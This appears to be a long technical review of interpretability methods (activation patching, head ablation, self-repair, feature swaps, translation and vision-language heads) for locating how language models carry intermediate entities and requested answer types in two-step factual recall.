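If a head carries only the real country, a probe on it would still score above chance (2.5%) on the control. Knowing the real country narrows the choice to ten universities, and the probe can guess the most common invented country among them, which would be right a little under 20% of the time. An accuracy of 95% on the real countries and 18% on the invented ones would therefore be close to what a pure intermediate-entity head should produce.

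David and Fomin used a related control for similarity. For each new order, they randomly reassigned the day names to the vectors 2,000 times and calculated how well the distances matched that order after each reassignment. In the two largest models, the real assignment matched better than almost all the random ones. For the map of Italy and Spain, reassigning the country names would be useless because swapping the two names leaves the groups unchanged. The researcher would have to reassign individual source entities or include more countries.

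### A control plan for one head

Head 30 of layer 24 is a good candidate for a full set of controls, because the main results come from swapping it together with head 31. Suppose the recipient prompt asks for the capital of the country Florence is in, and the donor prompt asks for the calling code of the country Nagoya University is in. The main score could be the logit of "Tokyo" minus the average logit of all other capitals except "Rome". If a swap only removes the information about Italy and makes every other capital a little more likely, this score should hardly change.

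| Run | What the researcher inserts | Prediction if the head carries the country |
|---|---|---|
| Main swap | The head's output for Nagoya University | "Tokyo" rises |
| Self-patch | The head's own output for Florence | No logit changes |
| Same country | Its output for the Colosseum in a calling-code prompt | "Rome" stays ahead and "39" doesn't rise |
| Unrelated donor | Its output for Oshawa in a calling-code prompt | "Ottawa" rises and "Tokyo" doesn't |
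| Scrambled donor | Its output for Nagoya University with the dimensions rearranged | "Tokyo" doesn't rise |
| Wrong position | Its output for Nagoya University, at an earlier comma | "Tokyo" rises much less or not at all |
| Other heads | Another head's output for Nagoya University | "Tokyo" rises much less |

A researcher can test all 30 heads in layer 24 other than 30 and 31, instead of sampling them at random. The probability that head 30 would have the largest effect of these 31 heads by chance is 1/31, or about 3%. Including the two layers on each side gives 158 comparison heads and lowers the probability to 0.6%. Some of these heads may carry the country too, since pairs in layers 22 and 24 also responded to companies in the other set of puzzles. A few strong results among the comparison heads would therefore be worth following up and wouldn't necessarily count against head 30.

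The researcher should repeat the plan for perhaps 30 pairs of countries that weren't used to find the head, with several prompts for each pair. Prompts about the same two countries aren't independent, so the researcher should average the results within each pair before testing for significance. Robbani had 240 test items from 12 pairs of groups, and one of his effects had a $p$-value of 0.0027 when he treated the items as independent but 0.019 when he treated each pair as one observation.

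Suppose the main swap raises the score for "Tokyo" by 5 logits. If the scrambled donor raises it by 4, most of the effect comes from disturbing the network. If the Canadian donor raises it by 4, the head may carry something like "a foreign country" instead of Japan. If both controls have almost no effect but the same-country swap makes "39" more likely, the head carries the country together with some of the request for a calling code. If head 30 has no effect by itself but does when swapped together with head 31, the same plan should be run on the pair, with other pairs of heads as the comparison.

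## Removing heads and contrasting one-step with two-step questions

A head that carries an unstated country should matter more when the model has to work out the country than when the question names it. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim and colleagues used this idea to search for such heads in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open models with 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. Hong and colleagues had moved heads' outputs between prompts, whereas Kim and colleagues estimated how much each head contributes to different questions about the same facts, then removed or strengthened the heads that stood out. Their questions state both relations in words, in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

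### Shortcut questions and knowledge filters

The design of the questions comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, who built 82,020 chains of two facts from the Wikidata database. Kim and colleagues wrote five questions for each chain:

| Question | Example | Answer from the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step | What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper? | Ottawa |
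| First-step | What is the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper? | Canada |
| Second-step | What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa |
| Shortcut, no source entity | What is the capital of the country of citizenship of? | Ottawa |
| Shortcut, no first relation | What is the capital of Stephen Harper? | Ottawa |

They kept a chain for a given language only if the model answered the first-step and second-step questions correctly in that language and got both shortcut questions wrong in all five languages. For these chains, a wrong answer to the two-step question therefore reflects a failure to combine the two facts rather than a missing fact.

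The shortcut questions are negative controls. A model that answers "Ottawa" by going from Harper to Canada and then to Canada's capital needs both Harper's name and the citizenship relation, so it should fail when either is missing. If it still answers "Ottawa" without Harper's name, it may be giving a common answer, and if it does so without the relation, it may have a direct association between Harper and Ottawa. Biran and colleagues, for example, discard "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model also answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is". Their two shortcut filters removed 10% to 14% of the chains in the six models they tested.

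These filters can make mistakes in both directions. A model might reasonably read the odd question "What is the capital of Stephen Harper?" as asking for the capital of Harper's country and answer it through two-step recall, but the filter would still discard that chain. A wrong answer to such a question also doesn't prove that a direct association plays no part in answering the full question. The controls apply to the model's answers, not to particular heads, because the shortcut questions aren't used in any head's score.

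The filters left between 2,654 chains (Qwen in Chinese) and 10,059 (Llama in English). The models could produce both facts in every chain, but they answered only 25% to 41% of the two-step questions correctly, depending on the model and language.

### The score

To estimate a head's importance, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method from Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*. Imagine multiplying a head's output by a number $m$, which is normally 1. The slope of the model's loss with respect to $m$ gives an estimate of what would happen if $m$ fell to 0 and switched the head off:

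$$\mathcal{L}(m=0) - \mathcal{L}(m=1) \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m}$$

A slope of −0.09 means that switching off the head should raise the loss by about 0.09. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every head, which takes far less compute than removing 5,120 heads one by one.

Kim and colleagues calculated the importance $I$ of every head for first-step (FH), two-step (TH) and second-step (SH) questions, and combined the three values:

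$$\mathrm{BRS}(h) = z(I_{FH}) + z(I_{TH}) - z(I_{SH})$$

Here $z$ subtracts the average over all heads and divides by the standard deviation, so that the three kinds of question are on the same scale. This table shows the calculation for two invented heads:

| | First-step | Two-step | Second-step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all heads | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | |
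| Importance of head A | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 | |
| $z$ for head A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 + 3 − 0 = 6 |
| Importance of head B | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | |
| $z$ for head B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 = 0 |

Head A carries the country when the model has to infer it, and head B helps the model produce a capital. Both are equally important for the two-step question, so that question alone isn't enough to distinguish them. But the second-step question also asks for a capital, so subtracting its term cancels head B's contribution.

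The cancellation works only for heads that serve only the final output type. An output-concept head that handles every type of answer would carry "country" in the first-step question and "capital" in the other two. Its $z$ values might be 3, 3 and 3, for a score of 3 + 3 − 3 = 3. The output-concept heads that Hong and colleagues found in Gemma 2 respond to both capitals and calling codes, so they seem closer to this kind of head than to head B. A head that keeps the answer in Korean would also score 3.

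The subtraction would also count against a head that carries "Canada" to the last token whether the model infers the country or reads it in the question, even though such a head is an intermediate-entity head by any reasonable definition. The two country-passing heads that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2 small would be examples if they also pass on inferred countries.

### How much the subtraction contributes

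Kim and colleagues checked their score by recalculating it with some of the terms left out. Ranking the heads by the two-step term alone gave nearly the same order as the full score, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.962 (1 would mean identical orders). Dropping the other two terms changed the order about as little as writing the source entity's name in the language of the question instead of in English, which gave correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 with the original ranking.

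This is likely because most heads are about equally important for first-step and second-step questions, so the added term and the subtracted term mostly cancel.

The extra terms affected the final list of candidates more. For each language, Kim and colleagues took the top 10% of heads in Llama and the top 13% in Qwen, then kept only the heads on all five lists, which they call the general heads. The full score gave 191 candidates in Llama and 175 in Qwen, while the two-step term alone gave 305 and 291. These larger sets included 84% to 89% of the full-score candidates. Adding the first-step and second-step terms therefore removed nearly half of the heads that the two-step term alone selected.

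Kim and colleagues conclude that the extra terms narrow the list to heads that specialise in linking the two facts. That may be right, but a noisier score would also shorten the list, because fewer heads would be selected in all five languages.

They also tried two scores whose weights add up to zero, so that a head equally important for all three kinds of question would get 0. One was the two-step term minus the second-step term. The other kept all three terms but subtracted the second-step term twice. These scores had correlations of only 0.328 and 0.388 with the original ranking. The new lists contained 26% to 35% of the original candidates, though they were long enough to include about half to three-quarters of them. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, but it suggests that many of the original candidates matter about as much when the question names the country as when it doesn't.

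### Removing the heads

Next, Kim and colleagues removed each candidate by mean ablation, replacing its output with its average over 450 prompts. They kept a head if removing it raised the loss on the correct answer at all. Only 70 of the 191 general candidates in Llama and 42 of the 175 in Qwen passed.

This pass rate is surprisingly low for heads with high importance scores. It may be because Liu and colleagues count only cases in which a head lowers the loss, whereas the formula in Kim and colleagues' appendix takes the absolute value of the slope. If Kim and colleagues used that formula, a head that makes the correct answer less likely could rank as high as one that makes it more likely.

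They then removed all the remaining general heads together and tested the model on 100 two-step questions per language that it had answered correctly before the removal. The baseline was 20 random sets, each with the same number of heads from the same layers. The last column of the table shows results from the amplification experiment described below.

| Model and language | Rise in loss, general heads | Rise in loss, random heads | Ratio | Failures rescued at double strength |
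|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Korean | 2.07 | 0.053 | 39 | 41.0% |
| Llama, Chinese | 1.98 | 0.048 | 41 | 51.5% |
| Llama, Japanese | 1.68 | 0.040 | 42 | 51.7% |
| Llama, Spanish | 1.87 | 0.042 | 45 | 36.9% |
| Qwen, Korean | 1.15 | 0.014 | 83 | 23.0% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 1.02 | 0.020 | 52 | 31.7% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 0.92 | 0.012 | 75 | 12.0% |
| Qwen, Spanish | 0.84 | 0.009 | 89 | 34.8% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. For Llama in Korean, the loss rose from 0.72 to 2.79, so the typical probability fell from about 49% to 6%. For Qwen in Spanish, the typical probability fell from about 35% to 15%.

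The rises are more informative than the ratios. Removing the chosen heads had about half as much effect in Qwen as in Llama, but Qwen has the highest ratios because removing random heads from it did almost nothing. A ratio of 89 means that the chosen heads matter much more than typical heads in the same layers, as expected when the filter kept only heads whose removal raised the loss.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control in GPT-2 small, searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did about as much damage as the three they were studying. For Llama and Qwen, the most useful comparison would be with heads that are just as important for second-step questions. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of removal on two-step questions only. If removing the 70 general heads did just as much harm on one-step questions such as "What is the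 capital of Canada?", the model would need those heads for factual questions of any kind.

### Amplifying the heads

Kim and colleagues also amplified the general heads, multiplying their outputs by up to 2, on questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in the other language. Without amplification, the success rate on these questions is zero by definition. Doubling the outputs raised the average success rate to 45.3% in Llama and 25.3% in Qwen, while amplifying random heads from the same layers raised it to only 10.2% and 5.4%. The highest rate was 51.7%, for Llama in Japanese. The Chinese figure for Qwen is imprecise because it comes from only 79 questions.

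Amplification also made some correct answers wrong. At double strength, Llama still answered 89.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and Qwen 87.3%. On a mixed set of 400 questions, half of them previously answered correctly, Llama gained 90 correct answers and lost 22, while Qwen gained 57 and lost 24. Scores on a general knowledge test in English changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, or about four of its 194 questions.

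Kim and colleagues found that the length of the heads' outputs differed by only about 1% between successful and failed questions, which suggests that the failures didn't happen because the heads delivered the country too weakly. The outputs might have pointed in a slightly wrong direction, or other components might have outweighed them.

### Why removal doesn't identify what a head carries

Mean-ablating the head raises the loss on "Ottawa" whether the head carried Canada or the request for a capital, so we can't tell from the loss which information was missing.

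The other answers could help show whether the model has lost the country or the request. If it has lost only the country, probability should shift to other capitals, such as "Tokyo" and "Paris". If it has lost only the request, probability should shift to "Canada" or to other facts about Canada.

The same ambiguity affects amplification. When the model answers "Florida" for Tampa, as in the *MicroLens* tests, strengthening the request for a capital might correct the error without changing the information about Florida. Amplifying an intermediate-entity head should instead help when the model names the capital of the wrong place. Sorting the questions that amplification fixed according to the model's original wrong answer would show which kind of correction happened more often.

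Another possible explanation for the heads that Kim and colleagues call language-specific is that many passed the selection test by chance. To find them, they set aside the general candidates and took the 204 heads with the highest scores in each of the four languages other than English. Between 46% and 60% of these passed the mean ablation test, roughly what chance would produce if removing single heads had no effect. Removing the final sets did raise the loss, by 0.08 to 0.33 in Llama and 0.50 to 0.93 in Qwen. Doubling the strength of these heads corrected 4.8% to 17.2% of all failures in their own language.

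But these heads may simply help the model process or produce Korean or Japanese. Liu and colleagues applied the same importance measure to ordinary Wikipedia articles, without any two-step questions, and found heads that mattered mainly for one language. In the multilingual model Aya-23-8B, switching off the heads for Chinese raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts text) on Chinese text from 8.66 to 14.1. Switching off random heads raised it only to 8.94. A head of this kind would matter for all three types of question and so keep a positive score after the subtraction.

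### Reading the layer with Patchscopes

Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique in which a model describes one of its own vectors, to try to find out what the language-specific heads carry. The researcher saves a vector while the model processes a question, then runs the model on a second prompt, which contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung followed by "x". The saved vector replaces the one at "x", and the model continues the text. If the vector came from a question about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country and the model then describes Australia, the vector presumably contained information about Australia.

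The vector in this experiment was the state of the whole layer, not the output of the head under test. It includes the contributions of hundreds of other heads and is the same for all 64 heads in the layer, so the test can't show which of them supplied Australia, or whether any did.

Kim and colleagues didn't apply the test to the general heads, which have by far the largest effects on the Llama results, so there is no direct evidence about what those heads contain.

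The test was also lenient, because a head passed if the intermediate entity appeared anywhere in the text in at least one of five trials. Requiring three successes reduced the total for the four languages from 59 heads to 14 in Llama and from 184 to 71 in Qwen. Requiring five left one head in Llama and ten in Qwen.

The model can retrieve new facts while it writes the description, so even repeated successes might not mean that the vector contained the intermediate entity. If the vector contained only Rod Laver, a description of him would probably mention Australia. One published success involved a question about the founder of the company that developed Windows Update. In the generated text, Samsung makes a computer that runs Windows XP Pro, and Microsoft created Windows XP Pro. Microsoft is the intermediate entity, but its mention seems to come from an association with Windows. A control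 with vectors from the first-step entity alone, such as "Rod Laver" in an unrelated sentence, would show how often this happens.

Biran and colleagues had already found that Patchscopes can recover the intermediate entity when the model fails to use it. They counted the entity as recovered if at least one of three samples succeeded. In Llama 3 70B, they recovered it from the last token in 46% of the two-step questions the model answered correctly and in 46% of those it got wrong. Recovering the entity is therefore weak evidence that it contributed to the answer.

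Inserting only the head's own output into the description prompt would better test what that output contains. Hong and colleagues' transplant, scored by the type-corrected answer, would better test the head's role.

### When later components compensate

Removing an important head can also make it look unimportant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, replaced the outputs of whole attention layers in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer in response, and late MLPs, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, reduced it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. If such a layer contributes 5 logits to "Ottawa", removing it would lower the answer's logit by only about 1.5.

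*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar but incomplete compensation when individual heads were removed from models of various sizes and families.

Gong and colleagues studied a well-known example in GPT-2 small, in which three heads help the model complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing all three heads lowered the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because the contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the three heads and held the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

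To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much each head matters before and after removing the main heads, and ranked the heads by the increase. This ranking identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing the damage-matched sets of heads instead gave a score of about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

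Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on after a removal. In their account, some components already work against the main one in the intact model, and removing the main component also removes the reason for their opposition. They model a later component's contribution to the answer as

$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the main component's signal, with 1 as its normal value and 0 as no signal. Suppose $\mathrm{own}$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is −2. The later component then lowers the correct answer's score by 2 in the intact model and has no effect after the removal. A researcher would see a gain of 2 and might conclude that a backup had taken over. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components followed such a line, and 52 of them had a negative $\gamma$.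 Apart from a check on the GPT-2 small example, this evidence comes from a single task.

Kim and colleagues chose mean ablation over setting outputs to zero partly because zeroing can trigger backup mechanisms. But mean ablation doesn't prevent this compensation, since the study that discovered the backup heads in GPT-2 small also used it. Ahmad and colleagues add that mean ablation removes a signal only on average. Suppose a component's value differs by 10 between the true and false versions of a statement, and the overall average is 0.5 away from their midpoint. Replacing the value with that average leaves a tenth of the normal signal. If the two values differ by only 0.5, the same offset inserts a signal of twice the normal strength.

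In Llama and Qwen, 254 candidate general heads failed the single-head test, some possibly because other heads compensated for their removal. Removing the remaining heads together prevents them from compensating for one another, but heads outside the set can still compensate for them. The general heads could therefore contribute more than the measured rise in loss indicates.

Compensation is a particular problem for comparisons between one-step and two-step questions. When the question contains the word "Canada", later heads can retrieve it from there after an earlier head is removed. When the model had to infer Canada, later heads may have no other source for it. Suppose removing a head would raise the loss by 2 on both questions without compensation, but later heads undo 70% of the rise on the one-step question and only 10% on the two-step question. The measured rises would be 0.6 and 1.8,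 and the head would appear to specialise in two-step recall. Repeating the removals with all later components held at their original outputs would show how much of the difference comes from the head's direct contribution to the answer.

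## The same separation in learned features, languages and images

The wrong answers a model gives after an intervention can show what kind of information it has lost. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 98%. When they suppressed its representation of Dallas, the model mostly named other state capitals, including "Albany" and "Sacramento", each with a probability of about a third. When they suppressed its representation of "say a capital", it gave continuations that weren't capitals.

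These experiments intervened on learned features rather than attention heads, so they can show that the model separates the two kinds of information, but not which heads are involved.

### Features for Texas and for "say a capital"

A feature here is a unit in a replacement network that Lindsey and colleagues trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. The model's own neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The replacement network has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name.

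Lindsey and colleagues labelled features by examining the texts that activate them and the tokens they make more likely, then grouped related features by hand. The "Texas" group contains features that respond to various Texas-related subjects but not to Dallas or Austin in particular. In the "say a capital" group, one feature promotes the names of US state capitals, another mainly promotes the capitals of countries, and a third often activates just before the name of a country's capital.

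This grouping involves some judgement. Lindsey and colleagues placed one feature in a "say Austin" group because "Austin" is the token it promotes most, although the feature responds to landmarks in central Texas and might seem to belong in the "Texas" group.

They then traced how the groups influence one another. "Dallas" activates "Texas", with some help from the word "state", while "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together raise the score of "Austin". "Dallas" also links directly to "say Austin", bypassing "Texas".

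The researchers suppressed a group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and suppressing "capital" did the reverse. This is a double dissociation between groups of features, although on a single prompt. The changes in the model's answers are better evidence than the changes in other features, because the method guarantees some of the predicted effects by holding features at fixed values up to a chosen layer.

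Swapping one place for another tests the role of "Texas" more directly. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated features from a similar prompt about another city:

| City in the donor prompt | Features inserted in place of "Texas" | Answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | Sacramento |
| Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
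| Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

The swaps that needed a stronger insertion all involved places that aren't US states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the rest of the computation.

All the donor prompts asked for a capital, so "Sacramento" is also the donor's own answer. The claim that the swap transferred California, rather than the answer "Sacramento", therefore depends on the feature labels. A donor prompt asking for the largest city in Oakland's state would test the claim without relying on those labels. Its own answer would be "Los Angeles", but if the claim is right, inserting its "California" features into the Dallas prompt should still produce "Sacramento".

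Unlike the Oshawa puzzle, the Dallas prompt contains the word "capital", so the "say a capital" features don't show how a model infers the requested type from examples.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. But the Dallas result isn't unique to one model. *ADAG* (2026), which describes a way to interpret such graphs automatically, reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In both cases, people interpreted the graphs by hand.

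### Tracing attention between features

The replacement network substitutes only for the MLPs. Lindsey and colleagues held the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. A link between features at two different tokens therefore sums the contributions of all the heads that connect them. The link doesn't show whether one head carried Texas and another carried "capital", or why any head attended where it did.

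This omission matters in another of their examples, in which the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. They replaced one set of features at a time. Replacing the "antonym" features with "synonym" features produced a synonym in the language of the prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", and replacing the features that track the prompt's language changed the language of the answer.

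The requested operation, the word it applies to and the output language can be changed independently, at least under strong interventions. The synonym features had to be about four times as strong as in an ordinary synonym prompt before they changed the answer. But the graph couldn't show how "small" led to "large", because the antonym features seem to act by changing where heads attend.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If $x_q$ is the residual stream at the querying token, which receives the information, and $x_k$ is the one at a token the head might read, the score is

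$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i\sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \left(f_i^\top W_{QK}\, f_j\right) + \text{remaining terms}$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $f_i$ at the querying token, and $b_j$ is the strength of feature $f_j$ at the other token. The remaining terms cover biases and whatever the features do not capture. If "opposite" has strength 2 at the last token, "adjective" has strength 3 at the French word "petit", and the bracketed term is 0.5 for this pair, then the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

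They also calculated how much each head contributes to a link from a feature $s$ in one layer to a feature $t$ in the next:

$$a_s\, a_t\, \left(v_t^\top W_O W_V\, v_s\right) A_{ts}$$

Features $s$ and $t$ have strengths $a_s$ and $a_t$ and vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$. The head's attention weight from the token of $t$ to the token of $s$ is $A_{ts}$. In the Dallas prompt, these quantities could help identify the heads that carry information about Texas.

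In the French antonym prompt, a limited group of heads carried the link from "small" to "large", and "opposite" features at the querying token helped direct their attention. Suppressing those features made the model predict, instead of "grand", "petit" itself and words with similar meanings, such as "faible".

The output of these heads depends on the requested operation, which affects the attention weights, and on the word "small", which supplies the information they read. Swapping their whole output between prompts would therefore probably transfer some of both. A researcher could separate the two by swapping only the queries, or only the values, which are the vectors that $W_V$ produces from the tokens a head reads.

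The calculation explains the score for one pair of tokens, but the final attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Other heads can compensate for an intervention, too. To change the answer in an example about repeating a name, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. When they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many.

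### Concept and output language in translation

Translation involves a similar pair of factors, the concept a word expresses and the language of the answer. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) studied one-word translations in Meta's Llama 2 7B. In its main illustration, the donor prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the recipient prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Each prompt begins with five solved translations.

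They copied the whole residual stream at the last token from the donor to the recipient, one layer at a time. They then added up the probabilities of all suitable words for each of the four combinations of concept and language. Averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, the favoured answer changed with depth:

| Layer of the swap | Answer the model favours | Concept | Output language |
|---|---|---|---|
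| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Recipient's | Recipient's |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian | Recipient's | Donor's |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian | Donor's | Donor's |

The Italian word "limone" is like the answer "1" in the Chicago example, with the recipient's content and the donor's answer type.

These swaps never produced the fourth combination, "book" in Chinese. To get it, Dumas and colleagues moved the swap to the last token of the word to be translated and replaced the residual stream there from a chosen layer to the end of the network. The model then gave "book" in Chinese with high probability, as long as the replacement began no later than layer 15. After that layer, the last token of the prompt already contained the concept.

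Each factor can therefore change without the other. However, the model might still store a separate version of each concept for every language. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept from prompts with five different input languages. If each vector is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average over $k$ prompts is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

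Averaging vectors from prompts with different language pairs preserves the concept and blurs the languages together. The model translated the concept into Chinese better from this average than from a single vector. If the representations were specific to each language, the average should have been an incoherent mixture that the model couldn't use well. Averaging prompts with the same language pair gave no such improvement, so the gain didn't come simply from averaging out noise. Several other models showed the same pattern, including Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

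These results can't be traced to particular heads, because the swaps replaced the whole residual stream. The model might separate the two factors across different heads or within individual heads.

The order of the two factors also needs some care because later heads can undo an early swap by attending to the recipient's prompt again, as in Gemma 2. The switch at layer 12 therefore shows roughly when the model stops collecting the output language at the last token, and the switch around layer 16 shows the same for the concept.

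In Gemma 2, the depth of the heads suggested the opposite order, with the country before the output concept. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues also found the opposite order in multilingual factual recall. The order seems to depend on the task, or on how researchers measure it.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, used prompts for translating whole sentences between English and ten other languages to search for individual heads. The prompts contain solved examples but no language names. To find language heads, they replaced the example translations with correct translations into a mixture of other languages. To find what they call translation heads, they replaced the example translations with unrelated sentences in the same output language, which resembles the shuffled answers in the Gemma 2 experiments. They then replaced the output of one head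 at a time with its average output from intact prompts and measured how much more likely the correct next token became.

In Gemma-3-12B, fewer than 1% of the heads stood out. The top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for translation had a Jaccard index of 0.13 (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one), which means the lists share about 23% of their heads. Two random lists of that size would share about 5%, so the lists are mostly different but overlap more than chance would predict.

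The effects of removing the heads depended on the translation direction. In translation from English, switching off 1% of the language heads left the model unable to write in the target language, and it mixed several languages in one sentence. Switching off translation heads lowered the quality more gradually and often made the model repeat the source sentence. A repeated English sentence is also in the wrong language, so the two failures partly overlap.

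When translating into English, the model kept writing English whichever heads were disabled, but disabling translation heads sharply reduced the translation quality. Lasnier and colleagues think English is the model's default, so it needs the language heads mainly to produce other languages. A default output type could therefore hide the effect of the heads that carry the request.

Translation heads are also a poor counterpart to intermediate-entity heads, because they carry the instruction to preserve a sentence's meaning rather than the meaning itself. When Lasnier and colleagues inserted average outputs from 1% of each kind of head into a prompt with no examples or instructions, the model translated about as well as with an explicit instruction. The translation-head averages worked about as well when they came from a different language pair, except with poorly supported languages such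 as Wolof. This is good evidence that the model separates two parts of the request, but weaker evidence that it separates the request from the content.

### Separate heads for shape and language in an image model

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) varied the content and the output language together and tested two sets of heads on both. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model (VLM) that accepts images as well as text and has 1,152 attention heads in its language component. They showed it images containing coloured shapes and asked "What shape is the green marker?" in English, German, French or Chinese.

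Suppose the recipient prompt is in English and its green marker is a circle, while the donor prompt is in French and its green marker is a star. The answer "star" would mean that a swap transferred the shape but not the language, and "cercle" would mean the opposite. Gandikota and colleagues swapped the outputs of 32 heads that read the image, which they call gaze heads, or of 16 language heads:

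| Swapped heads | Donor's shape in the recipient's language | Recipient's shape in the donor's language |
|---|---|---|
| 32 gaze heads | 82.0% | Never |
| 16 language heads | Never | 95.3% |
| Equal numbers of random heads | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The effects of the heads clearly cross over here, unlike in the experiments on Gemma 2. Depth can't explain the crossover because the gaze heads and the language heads are in nearly the same range of layers, 19 to 34 and 19 to 35 respectively.

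The way the heads were selected isn't a serious problem either. Gandikota and colleagues had picked the gaze heads with a different task about letters, which didn't favor heads that ignore the language of the question. The search for language heads did favor heads that keep the recipient's shape, because it scored that shape's name in the donor's language. But they used 200 pairs of prompts to rank heads, 100 to decide how many to swap, and 500 new pairs for the final results.

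The results describe the model's final answer, so "never" doesn't mean the gaze heads had no effect on the language. The logit differences would show whether the effect on the other factor is close to zero. The results also apply to whole sets of heads, and a set of 32 could include a few that carry both kinds of information.

Gandikota and colleagues also converted the gaze heads' outputs into scores for words. The scores for the same image in two languages had a cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.50 for two images in the same language. They conclude that the heads return a concept rather than a word. However, the highest-scoring words were always English or Chinese, even when the question was in French or German. The heads might instead supply something close to an English or Chinese word that later layers translate, which would produce the same result in the swaps.

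The letter task is closer to two-step recall. Each image is a row of panels, and each panel has a shape and a letter. A typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?" The model has to find the star's panel and then read its letter. The panel is an unstated intermediate result, although the model gets it from the image rather than from stored knowledge.

When Gandikota and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at the last token, the recipient's answer hardly ever changed up to layer 20. In layers 23 to 29, the model usually gave the letter that the recipient's image has in the donor's panel. Like the type-corrected answer, this letter combines the donor's intermediate result with information from the recipient, and it doesn't correctly answer either question. From layer 30, the model gave the donor's own letter in at least 95% of cases.

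They also swapped the queries and values of the gaze heads separately. Swapping only the queries transferred the donor's panel in 74.0% of cases. When only the values came from the donor's image, the model gave the letter in the recipient's panel of that image in 93.7% of cases. The panel therefore determines where these heads attend, while their output carries the letter. Swapping only whole outputs would not reveal this separation.

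### How closely output language resembles output concept

The designs differ in which factors they vary and which effects they measure:

| Study | What the researchers change | Do both factors differ between prompts? | Do they test each intervention on both factors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Outputs of pairs of heads | Only in the search for intermediate-entity heads | No |
| Lindsey and colleagues, Dallas prompt | Groups of features | No, only the place differs | Yes, by suppression |
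| Dumas and colleagues | Residual stream at one token | Yes | Yes, but without identifying heads |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Individual heads and small sets | No, they corrupt one factor at a time | Partly |
| Gandikota and colleagues | Sets of heads | Yes | Yes |

Gandikota and colleagues have the strongest evidence for separate heads, but their output types are languages. Changing the language gives the same thing another name, such as "cercle" for "circle", while changing "capital" to "calling code" requires a different fact about the country. The image model can identify the shape before selecting a language, but knowing that Oshawa is in Canada doesn't determine whether the answer is "Ottawa" or "1".

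Specialised heads are also more useful for languages than for narrower types of answer, because the output language affects nearly every word a model writes, while requests for calling codes are rare. Finding language heads is therefore only modest evidence that a model has separate heads for those narrower types.

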